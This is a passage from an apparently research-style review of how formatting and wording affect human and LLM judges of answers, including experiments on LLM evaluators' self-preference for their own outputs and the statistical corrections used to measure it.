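Length is harder to classify because, as Hu and colleagues stress, extra information makes an answer longer. Comparing answers at equal length therefore suits a benchmark that people might game with padding but not one meant to reward completeness.

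### When a clue works and when it fails

Suppose 60% of answers are right, and that 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones are well formatted. Out of 100 answers, 42 are right and well formatted and 16 are wrong and well formatted. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{formatted})=\frac{0.6\times0.7}{0.6\times0.7+0.4\times0.4}=\frac{0.42}{0.58}\approx 72\%.$$

A plain answer has a 0.18/0.42, or about 43%, chance of being right. Formatting is an even stronger clue when comparing two answers. If one of two independent answers is formatted and the other is plain, and exactly one is right, the formatted one is right 78% of the time.

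Whether to rely on formatting as a clue depends on how long checking takes. If a wrong verdict wastes an hour, whether it accepts an error or rejects a good answer, then accepting a formatted answer unchecked wastes 28% of an hour on average, or about 17 minutes. Rejecting a plain one unchecked wastes about 26 minutes. If a reliable check takes 20 minutes, it makes sense to check the plain answers and accept the formatted ones unchecked.

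A reader who treats formatting as a clue to correctness would look biased in a rewriting experiment. Removing the formatting from an answer would lower the reader's estimate that it is correct from 72% to 43%, although the claims had not changed. The estimate would be wrong for that pair, but the rule would still work well for ordinary answers. This defence works best when the evaluator sees one version at a time. If two versions with the same wording appear side by side, the evaluator can see that they make the same claims, so the formatting gives no reason to think one more correct. GPT-4 Turbo's strong preference for bold text in such pairs is therefore hard to explain as a sensible use of that clue.

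Now suppose the writers of wrong answers learn to format 70% of them too. The chance that a formatted answer is right falls back to

$$\frac{0.6\times0.7}{0.6\times0.7+0.4\times0.7}=60\%,$$

the same as for any answer. Out of habit, some readers will go on accepting formatted answers and rejecting plain ones. They used to be correct 66% of the time, and are now correct only 54% of the time, which is worse than accepting everything.

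The economist Michael Spence argued in 1973 that a signal stays informative if it is harder for weak candidates to send than for strong ones, so that only the strong find it worth sending. Formatting doesn't meet this condition when a language model writes the answer, because the model can add asterisks to a wrong answer as easily as to a right one. Dubois and colleagues make a similar point about benchmarks, that a feature may predict people's preferences at first but become less predictive once developers optimise for the score.

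#### What happened to written clues

In at least one market, tailored writing has already stopped being evidence of quality. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied proposals for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where bids in their sample ran from $30 to $250. Before language models came into wide use, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored to the job improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the bid by $26. Tailoring reflected effort and predicted whether the worker would complete the job, so employers had good reason to value it. After language models came into wide use, tailoring no longer predicted completion, and employers were willing to pay much less for it.

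Galdin and Silbert also simulated the earlier market without any written signal. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures depend on an economic model fitted to the earlier data, so they are less certain than the change in what tailoring predicted.

A feature of presentation that usually indicates higher quality can come to indicate lower quality. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, measured the complexity of the writing in preprints from three large archives. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue among papers with no sign of help from a language model, but with a lower chance among papers with such signs. Reviewers' scores at a large machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.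 In the numerical example, this would happen if 90% of wrong answers were well formatted, because good formatting would then lower the chance of being right to 54%. The study can't show that language models caused the reversal, because its detector of model use was imperfect and used only abstracts, and authors chose for themselves whether to use a model.

Some evaluators notice when polished writing is no longer reliable evidence of quality. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that the arrival of AI improved the quality of applicants' essays, yet applicants who submitted AI-written essays had lower admission rates than otherwise similar applicants. Admissions officers could often recognise these essays and marked down those they suspected of being AI-written. Readers of everyday messages seem to adapt less. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) found that people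 still form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, even though the writers may well have used AI.

Automated judges also depend on clues that may not hold elsewhere. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested models that judge answers about images and tend to favour the more informative answer. In the original benchmark, the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, and the judges scored above 65%. When the researchers rebalanced the data so that it was wrong in half the pairs, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. A judge that ignored the image and always picked the more informative answer would score 68% on the first set and 50% on the second, so the real judges did little better.

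Developers might try to make wording a reliable clue to correctness again by having a model express doubt when its answer is probably wrong. Zhu and colleagues ranked answers by three measures of the model's confidence and reworded the least confident share to express doubt. If these measures had reliably identified wrong answers, hedging some intermediate share should have helped raters most. But in most settings the best policy was to hedge everything or nothing, and the gain in their balanced score was typically below 0.02.

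### Whether presentation helps readers

The strongest evidence that presentation can be useful comes from education. Psychologists there use "signalling" in a different sense from Spence's, for headings, bold type, colour and other cues that direct attention to the important parts of a text or picture. Schneider, Beege, Nebel and Rey combined 103 studies with 12,201 participants in a 2018 meta-analysis, which Clearinghouse Unterricht's *Gestaltung von Lernmaterial* (2018) summarises. The effects below are differences between group averages in standard deviations:

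| Outcome | Effect of signalling |
|---|---|
| Remembering the material | 0.53 |
| Applying it to new problems | 0.33 |
| Reduced mental effort | 0.25 |
| Motivation | 0.13 |
| Remembering, with headings or bold in text | 0.71 |
| Applying, with headings or bold in text | 0.35 |
| Remembering, in mathematics | 0.08 (not significant) |

An effect of 0.53 means that about 70% of people who studied with cues remembered more than the average person who studied without them. *Multimedia Design for Learning*, an overview of 29 reviews covering 1,189 studies, also places signalling among the design principles with the largest benefits.

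These results strongly suggest that formatting is more than decoration. But they concern learning, mostly by university students in laboratories, rather than choosing between answers. The teaching materials were also presumably correct, with cues placed by someone who knew which points mattered. Headings that help readers remember claims will probably do so even when the claims are false.

Tests of error-finding come closer to an evaluator's task. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, showed 125 students solutions to school mathematics problems in one of four layouts:

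| Layout | Correct verdicts | Found the faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Text in separate steps with coloured highlights | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Lines of simple code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Diagram of linked steps | 85.6% | 85.2% |

The benefit may be real, but nine of the ten solutions that each student saw contained a planted error. A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90% and beaten the average in every group, so the better layouts may have made students more suspicious rather than better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The figures for finding the faulty step are more convincing, because a student can't locate an error through suspicion alone. The three interactive layouts also added a summary of the problem and buttons for moving through the steps or the code, so the comparison tested much more than formatting.

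In *HoT* (2025), Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. A language model had highlighted the facts in its answers that came from the question. Half of the conditions kept the highlights and the other half showed the same text without them. Sixty-three students each judged ten answers, with up to two minutes for each:

| Version | Average time | Right answers judged correctly | Wrong answers judged correctly |
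|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 62 seconds | 78.8% | 72.2% |
| Highlighted | 47 seconds | 84.5% | 54.8% |

Highlights made people faster and more willing to accept an answer. In signal detection terms, the threshold for acceptance fell from 0.59 to 0.12, and sensitivity, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, fell from about 1.39 to 1.14. Accuracy dropped on wrong answers and rose on right ones, but the evidence for the drop is stronger. The drop is roughly 2.6 standard errors if the two groups were of similar size, while the rise is less than one.

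Nguyen and colleagues point out that language models are more often right than wrong, so highlights could still raise readers' overall accuracy. By their figures, this would happen if more than about 75% of the answers were right. If 90% were right, overall accuracy would rise from 78.2% to 81.5%, but readers would also accept 4.5 wrong answers in every 100 instead of 2.8. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm an undetected error does.

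Cues made people spend longer on the material in the education studies, but here they cut the time by a quarter. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the students may have used the highlights in place of checking. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found a similar pattern when people checked AI answers against documents. Explanations from a language model and passages retrieved from the source both saved time compared with reading the whole document. However, the explanations also made people rely more on the answers and made them worse at spotting the wrong ones, and the retrieved passages were the better compromise.

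### Human preference as a yardstick

Researchers often call an LLM judge biased when it favors a feature more often than people do. This comparison is useful because it doesn't require them to decide how much the feature should count. If people choose markdown 57% of the time and a judge chooses it 97%, the judge is a poor substitute for those people, whether or not markdown makes the responses better. The same is true of reward models that accept jargon far more often than readers do.

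However, the comparison measures only how much more biased the judge is than people are. Suppose padding adds nothing to an answer, and people and a judge both choose the padded version 60% of the time. The measured difference is zero, although both are biased. A judge that ignored padding would choose the padded version 50% of the time, 10 points below the human rate, and would look worse. Training a judge to match human votes therefore also teaches it the voters' biases.

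Dubois and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They treat Chatbot Arena as a "silver standard" because its voters may attend to surface features more than to facts. AlpacaEval's designers did not control for length at first, because people in their data had shown similar biases. Once the benchmark became a leaderboard, developers could exploit the judge's bias toward longer answers more than human voters would probably have allowed. A judge can therefore agree with people about ordinary answers and still fail on answers optimised to score well with it.

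Human judgments are a weak standard for correctness. Crowd workers in Wu and Aji's experiment tolerated factual errors that experts penalized, so how well a judge scores can depend on which people it has to match. In Kim and colleagues' study, participants who saw only the AI system's answer agreed with it more often when it was wrong. They were also more confident and spent less time on the question. The questions were deliberately hard, but people most need help with hard questions, and a judge that copied human verdicts on them would approve many errors.

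An alternative is to compare judges' preferences with direct measurements. Feuer and colleagues assembled a large collection of tests, SOS-Bench, and found that LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with the results. This is a good reason not to use those preferences as a measure of substance, but it doesn't show that they are worthless, because a test with fixed answers doesn't measure whether an explanation was easy to follow. The comparison of French votes with capability benchmarks has the same limitation.

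### Correctness and usefulness

Presentation should not affect a verdict on whether an answer is correct. That verdict should be checked against a known solution, a software test or a careful expert review. If a faithful restyling changes the verdict, the evaluator misjudged one of the two versions, and the check shows which. Showing all answers in one plain format removes the influence of markup, but not of length or tone. When it is impractical to check every answer, an evaluator can still use formatting as a clue, but should base its weight on a recent sample of checked answers. In the example, formatting multiplied the odds of being right by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75, and that ratio could fall to 1 with the next model.

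An evaluation of how useful an answer is should show readers the answer as they would see it in practice, with rendered headings and lists, because the formatting is part of what is being measured. Votes are a convenient measure of usefulness, but they don't show whether an answer helped readers or only swayed them. It is better to give readers a task afterwards, such as following the instructions, recalling the main point or finding a planted error, and measure how well they do it and how long they take. The test has to include wrong answers. With only correct ones, the highlights that Nguyen and colleagues studied would have appeared to improve both speed and accuracy.

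## Paraphrase tests of whether language models favour their own answers

An LLM judge sometimes compares an answer it wrote with one from another model. If it usually picks its own, it may be responding to the wording, either because it recognises its own text or because it favours familiar phrasing. It may also favour the same kind of content when judging as when writing, such as cautious advice. It may have misread the question when answering and misread it again when judging, or its answer may actually be better.

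Only the wording of an answer is a matter of style, and a paraphrase can test its effect by changing the words while keeping the claims. Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own answers, and self-recognition is its ability to tell its own text from other text. Neither term implies that the model has a concept of itself, and a model could favour its own text without being able to identify it.

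### Recognition and preference in news summaries

Most later work starts from an experiment by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised 2,000 news articles. The researchers then gave each model an article with two summaries, its own and one by another model or a person. In separate prompts, they asked which summary was better and which one the model had written. The scores were the probabilities that the model assigned to its own summary, averaged over both orders of presentation.

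GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time, while Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from human ones. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all favoured their own summaries. Better writing alone can't explain this. If GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 agreed about quality, the rate at which GPT-4 preferred its own summaries to GPT-3.5's and the rate at which GPT-3.5 preferred its own to GPT-4's would add up to 100%. The total was higher for every pair of models.

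Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using 500 articles. Recognition accuracy rose above 90%, and self-preference rose with it. Across the fine-tuned models, the two scores had a roughly linear relationship. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels, followed the same trend.

Panickssery and colleagues present this as evidence, but not proof, that recognition causes preference. Both prompts show the same kind of pair and ask for a choice, so a model that has learned to pick its own summary in reply to one question may also pick it in reply to the other. The experiment also had no independent measure of quality, as they acknowledge. They suggest paraphrasing the summaries to make recognition harder and then measuring preference again.

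### Rewording both answers

The full version of that test needs two more models. One paraphrases both answers, and the other, which has no stake in the result, judges the originals and the paraphrases. Suppose the judge's own answers win this often:

| | With the judge itself | With the outside judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 62% | 54% | 8 points |
| Paraphrased answers | 55% | 53% | 2 points |

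Let $w_J$ and $w_O$ be the win rates with the judge and the outside judge, and let a prime mark the paraphrased versions. The judge's 12-point lead over an even split then has three parts:

$$\underbrace{(w_J-w_O)-(w'_J-w'_O)}_{\text{wording: }8-2=6}\;+\;\underbrace{(w'_J-w'_O)}_{\text{specific to the judge: }2}\;+\;\underbrace{(w_O-50)}_{\text{quality: }4}.$$

The outside judge's figure also fell by a point, which suggests that paraphrasing slightly weakened the answers relative to their rivals. Wording may therefore account for less than the full 7-point fall from 62% to 55%.

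The result depends heavily on that correction. If the outside judge's figure had fallen from 54% to 50%, the wording effect would be only 3 points and the judge-specific part would be 5. A paraphrase can easily change relative quality, for example by tidying a clumsy answer more than a polished one or by dropping a caveat from only one of them. The calculation assumes that such changes affect both judges' verdicts equally. This assumption fails if the outside judge does not detect the missing caveat, or if it favours the paraphraser's style, which is a general problem with rewriters.

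The 2 points that remain may come from taste, shared mistakes or wording that survived the paraphrase. The 6 points that disappeared don't prove self-recognition, because a judge could favour familiar phrasing without recognising the answer as its own. Asking the judge to identify its own answer before and after the paraphrase would help to separate these explanations.

An estimate built from four win rates is also noisy. With 500 questions, the 6-point estimate would have a margin of error of almost 9 points if all the verdicts were independent. Verdicts on two versions of the same answer usually agree, which reduces the error, but a reliable test may still need well over a thousand questions.

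#### A test with humorous and attractive rewrites

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest real experiment. It measures bias as the judge's win rate for its own answers minus the win rate that a panel of other models gives them, which is the "gap" column above. The panel is needed because comparing only the two contestants' verdicts can suggest self-preference that the panel's verdicts don't support. For example, when Qwen2.5-72B's answers were compared with Llama-3.1-70B's, Qwen gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% and Llama gave them 50.0%, but the panel gave them 54.5%.

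DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote both answers in an "attractive" or a humorous style, and the researchers removed it from the panel for this test:

| Judge | Style | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before instruction training | Attractive | 18.7 points | 7.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, before instruction training | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |
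| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |

All four gaps shrank, but none disappeared. With 500 questions, only the drop for the smallest Llama model is clearly larger than chance would produce. The rewrites also did more than paraphrase, since making two answers funny may obscure a difference in how useful they are. To check that the meaning survived, the researchers plotted numerical representations of one model's answers before and after rewriting. The two sets overlapped, but such a plot would barely change if a rewrite altered a dose or dropped a "not".

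### Changing two words

Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, made a much smaller change. Models read passages of about 4,200 words, answered multiple-choice questions and explained their choices. Each then judged its own answer against a rival's. The key cases were those where the judge's answer was wrong and the rival's was right, so preferring its own was certainly a mistake. In these cases, judges were much more likely to favour an answer they identified as their own (a correlation of 0.63).

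Another model replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms and left the rival's alone. Self-recognition fell, and the judges picked the rival's correct answer more often. The paper gives exact figures for four additional judges:

| Judge | Picked the rival's correct answer: before, after | Recognised its own answer: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8%, 33.5% | 8.3%, 7.1% |
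| Kimi-K2 | 28.8%, 32.2% | 67.0%, 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.3%, 31.4% | 76.2%, 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6%, 63.9% | 46.2%, 42.8% |

Mistral improved the most, although it rarely recognised its own answers even before the synonym swaps. This is hard to explain if the swaps work only by hiding which model wrote the answer.

Clumsy synonyms could also have made the judge's answer worse, although the same changes had less effect on judges that had written neither answer, and human raters found no difference in 2,500 comparisons. But a change that only makes a judge less inclined to pick its own answer will raise accuracy when that answer is wrong and lower it when that answer is right. Across both kinds of case, accuracy rose for six of nine judges and fell for three. It fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3, which had one of the strongest preferences for its own wrong answers.

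#### When the judge paraphrased its rival

Mahbub and Feng expected a fuller paraphrase to work even better. They had the judge reword the rival's answer so that both answers were in the judge's style. Self-recognition and the judge's preference for its own wrong answers both increased.

Their explanation is that once style no longer separates the answers, the judge picks the one it agrees with and also assumes that it wrote that one. Self-preference would then come partly from wording and partly from shared belief. The judge may also have made the rival's case less convincing when paraphrasing an argument for an option it had rejected. This remains open because the human raters checked the synonym swaps but not these paraphrases. A better test would have used a neutral paraphraser for both answers and an outside judge.

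In a further experiment, the judge wrote the explanation for the rival's option and the rival wrote the explanation for the judge's, so the judge's wording and its belief favoured different options. The three stronger models became more likely to choose the rival's correct option when they had written the explanation for it, while the weaker models did not. Familiar wording may not be the cause, because stronger models may write better explanations.

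The evidence from code is cleaner, because software tests can check that a rewrite does the same thing as the original. Another model restyled incorrect programs by Llama-3.3-70B, and the researchers discarded any rewrite whose output changed. When Llama judged these programs against correct ones by GPT-3.5 Turbo, restyling raised its accuracy from 22.7% to 54.5%, but its self-recognition hardly moved, from 13.6% to 14.3%. These percentages probably come from only about 22 programs, but they suggest that style can affect a judge even when it doesn't recognise its own work.

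### Familiar text from a related model

This could happen if judges favour text they find easy to predict. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested this with four families of open models. Each judge assessed answers from another model in its family and from models in other families, but none of its own.

They first had to deal with quality. Let $P(j,c)$ be the average support that judge family $j$ gives to answers from family $c$. The obvious measure for family $f$ compares its support for its own family with its support for the other three. The corrected measure keeps the answers the same and compares the judges:

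$$\text{naive}=P(f,f)-\tfrac13\sum_{c\neq f}P(f,c),\qquad \text{corrected}=P(f,f)-\tfrac13\sum_{j\neq f}P(j,f).$$

The naive measure correlated at 0.95 with the quality of each family's answers. It made Qwen look heavily biased (16.0 points) and Yi unbiased (−0.4). After the correction, both came out at 7.6 points, and the four families averaged 6.7.

The judges gave tokens in answers from their own model family about twice the probability they gave tokens in other answers. Adding this difference in predictability to a regression cut the estimated family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues don't claim that predictability causes the preference. A text can be easy for a model to predict because the model would have made the same claims or because it would have used the same words, so this result doesn't isolate style either.

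### Replacing the judge's answer with another model's

A model often judges badly on the questions it answers wrongly, so it may pick its own wrong answer simply because it can't tell which answer is right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) checks for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question.

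Let $s_J(x,a,r)$ be the probability that judge $J$ votes for answer $a$ over the better answer $r$ to question $x$. If $o_J$ is the judge's own inferior answer and $o_K$ is the substitute, self-preference is

$$\Delta s_J(x)=s_J(x,o_J,r)-s_J(x,o_K,r),$$

averaged over the questions. On the mathematics test MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 54.1%. It gave the substitutes 34.1%, so 20 points of self-preference remained. Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers 32.9% and the substitutes 37.6%, which leaves no sign of self-preference.

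The researchers applied this baseline to four earlier sets of experiments, including those of Panickssery and colleagues and Mahbub and Feng. The table gives simple averages of their published results for each task:

| Task | Vote for own inferior answer | Left after the baseline | Results still significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 39.4% | 2.0 points | 2 of 11 |
| Code (MBPP+) | 32.7% | 4.4 | 7 of 11 |
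| Factual knowledge (MMLU) | 49.1% | 6.9 | 7 of 11 |
| General instructions (AlpacaEval) | 38.4% | 6.6 | 5 of 8 |
| Translation | 32.2% | 4.8 | 3 of 3 |
| Truthfulness | 35.0% | 11.0 | 3 of 3 |
| Long-document questions | 32.9% | −2.5 | 1 of 3 |
| News summaries | 48.3% | −20.7 | 0 of 4 |

Overall, Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of the measured self-preference to judges' general difficulty with these questions. The remaining 10.4% is spread unevenly across models. Larger Qwen models kept a clear preference for their own answers on several tasks, while many smaller models lost theirs completely.

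The negative figure for news summaries probably reflects the quality of the substitutes more than any bias in the judges. For GPT-4, the substitutes came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3. The method requires only that both summaries be worse than the reference, so one may be much worse than the other. If the newer models' summaries were better than GPT-4's, GPT-4 should have preferred them. The baseline is more convincing for mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, though one wrong solution can still be more plausible than another. The results held when the researchers used only substitutes with the same wrong answer as the judge, but the estimates were less precise.

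For the long-document questions, the rerun covered only three of the original five judges and left out DeepSeek-V3. Of those three, only Llama-4-Scout kept a significant preference, and it was also the only one that Mahbub and Feng had counted among the stronger models.

A model can still be an unreliable judge of its own work when the remainder is small. Qwen2.5-72B still gave its own wrong solutions more than half of the vote, which would mislead anyone relying on its verdict, whether the cause was authorship or a hard question. The remedy depends on the cause, because disguising the author can help only with the part that depends on authorship. A judge that can't solve the problem needs a reference solution or should be replaced with a better judge.

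### When a preference for one's own answers is justified

Strong models often have good reason to prefer their own answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested 11 judges on mathematics, factual questions and code, where correctness can be checked. They looked at pairs with exactly one correct answer. When Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer on MATH500, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still picked it 86% of the time.

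These figures are compatible because the model was seldom wrong. Suppose its own answer is the correct one in 96 of 100 pairs. If it picks its own answer in all 96 and in 86% of the other 4, about 96.5% of its votes for itself are correct. A judge that always picked its own answer without reading either would do nearly as well, at 96%. A high share of justified votes therefore doesn't show that the judge can recognise when the other answer is better, and the 86% suggests that this judge usually couldn't.

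The 86% figure is not directly comparable with the 54.1% in the judge-swap study, because the first counts final verdicts and the second averages the probabilities behind the votes. The studies also disagree about whether reasoning before the verdict helps. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that judges made fewer of these mistakes when they reasoned at length first. Roytburg and colleagues, who used the substitute answers as a baseline, found that reasoning helped some judges but increased self-preference in others, including several Qwen models.

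### Tests published in 2026

Most of these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, on pairs of answers meant to be equal in quality. They found that more capable models did not show less self-preference, and that comparing answers on one criterion at a time reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5%. Two outside models scored each answer out of 10, and a pair counted as equal if the two answers' average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. But the two models' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, so many "equal" pairs may have differed in quality.

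Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed the models' own wording instead of paraphrasing it. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, then rated one another's selections on a seven-point scale. The selections still reflected each model's taste enough for a simple classifier to identify the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

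After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, the researchers found an average self-preference of 0.003 points (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06). This excludes two judges that barely distinguished between selections, with at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores. Including them raised the average to 0.18, but this was no longer significant once the analysis allowed self-preference to vary between judges. Shared taste therefore had little effect on average here, though a taste in story elements may be weaker than a belief about which answer is correct.

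Labelling a selection "your own" instead of the work of "another language model" raised its score by 0.43 points, whoever had made it. In a repeat with research proposals that Claude Haiku 4.5 had rewritten in a common style, the same change of label raised overall scores by 0.20 on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. True authorship made no difference in either test. This was almost inevitable, because Chae and colleagues had matched the pairs using the judge's own unlabelled scores, which would already include any self-preference.

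The newest test finds a large effect in ordinary text. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight unlabelled answers. The measure of bias is the average rank that an answer got from the other seven judges minus the rank it got from its author, so differences in quality cancel out. On average, judges placed their own answers 1.22 places higher than the others did:

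| Judge | Average rank from the other judges | Average rank from itself | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | 2.22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 |

The average ranks, which follow from the published win rates and differences, show that the differences are a poor way to compare judges. Claude Opus 5 seems much less biased than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the other judges already ranked Claude Opus 5's answers second on average, so it could have moved them up by about one place at most.

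Showing the models' names reduced the average bias slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15 on a subset of 200 questions. This seems to conflict with the effect of labels on the story selections, but a judge may not treat "GPT-5.6 Sol" as its own name, whereas the label "your own selection" is unambiguous.

Ansari and colleagues think that judges respond to style, formatting or ways of reasoning, since most of the bias was present without model names. Their experiment can't separate these explanations because they didn't paraphrase the answers. The other seven judges are also an imperfect standard, and doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so a judge that disagrees with the panel may sometimes be right. If an unrelated model paraphrased all eight answers and the judges ranked them again, the new rankings would show how much of GPT-5.6 Sol's three-place advantage depends on wording.
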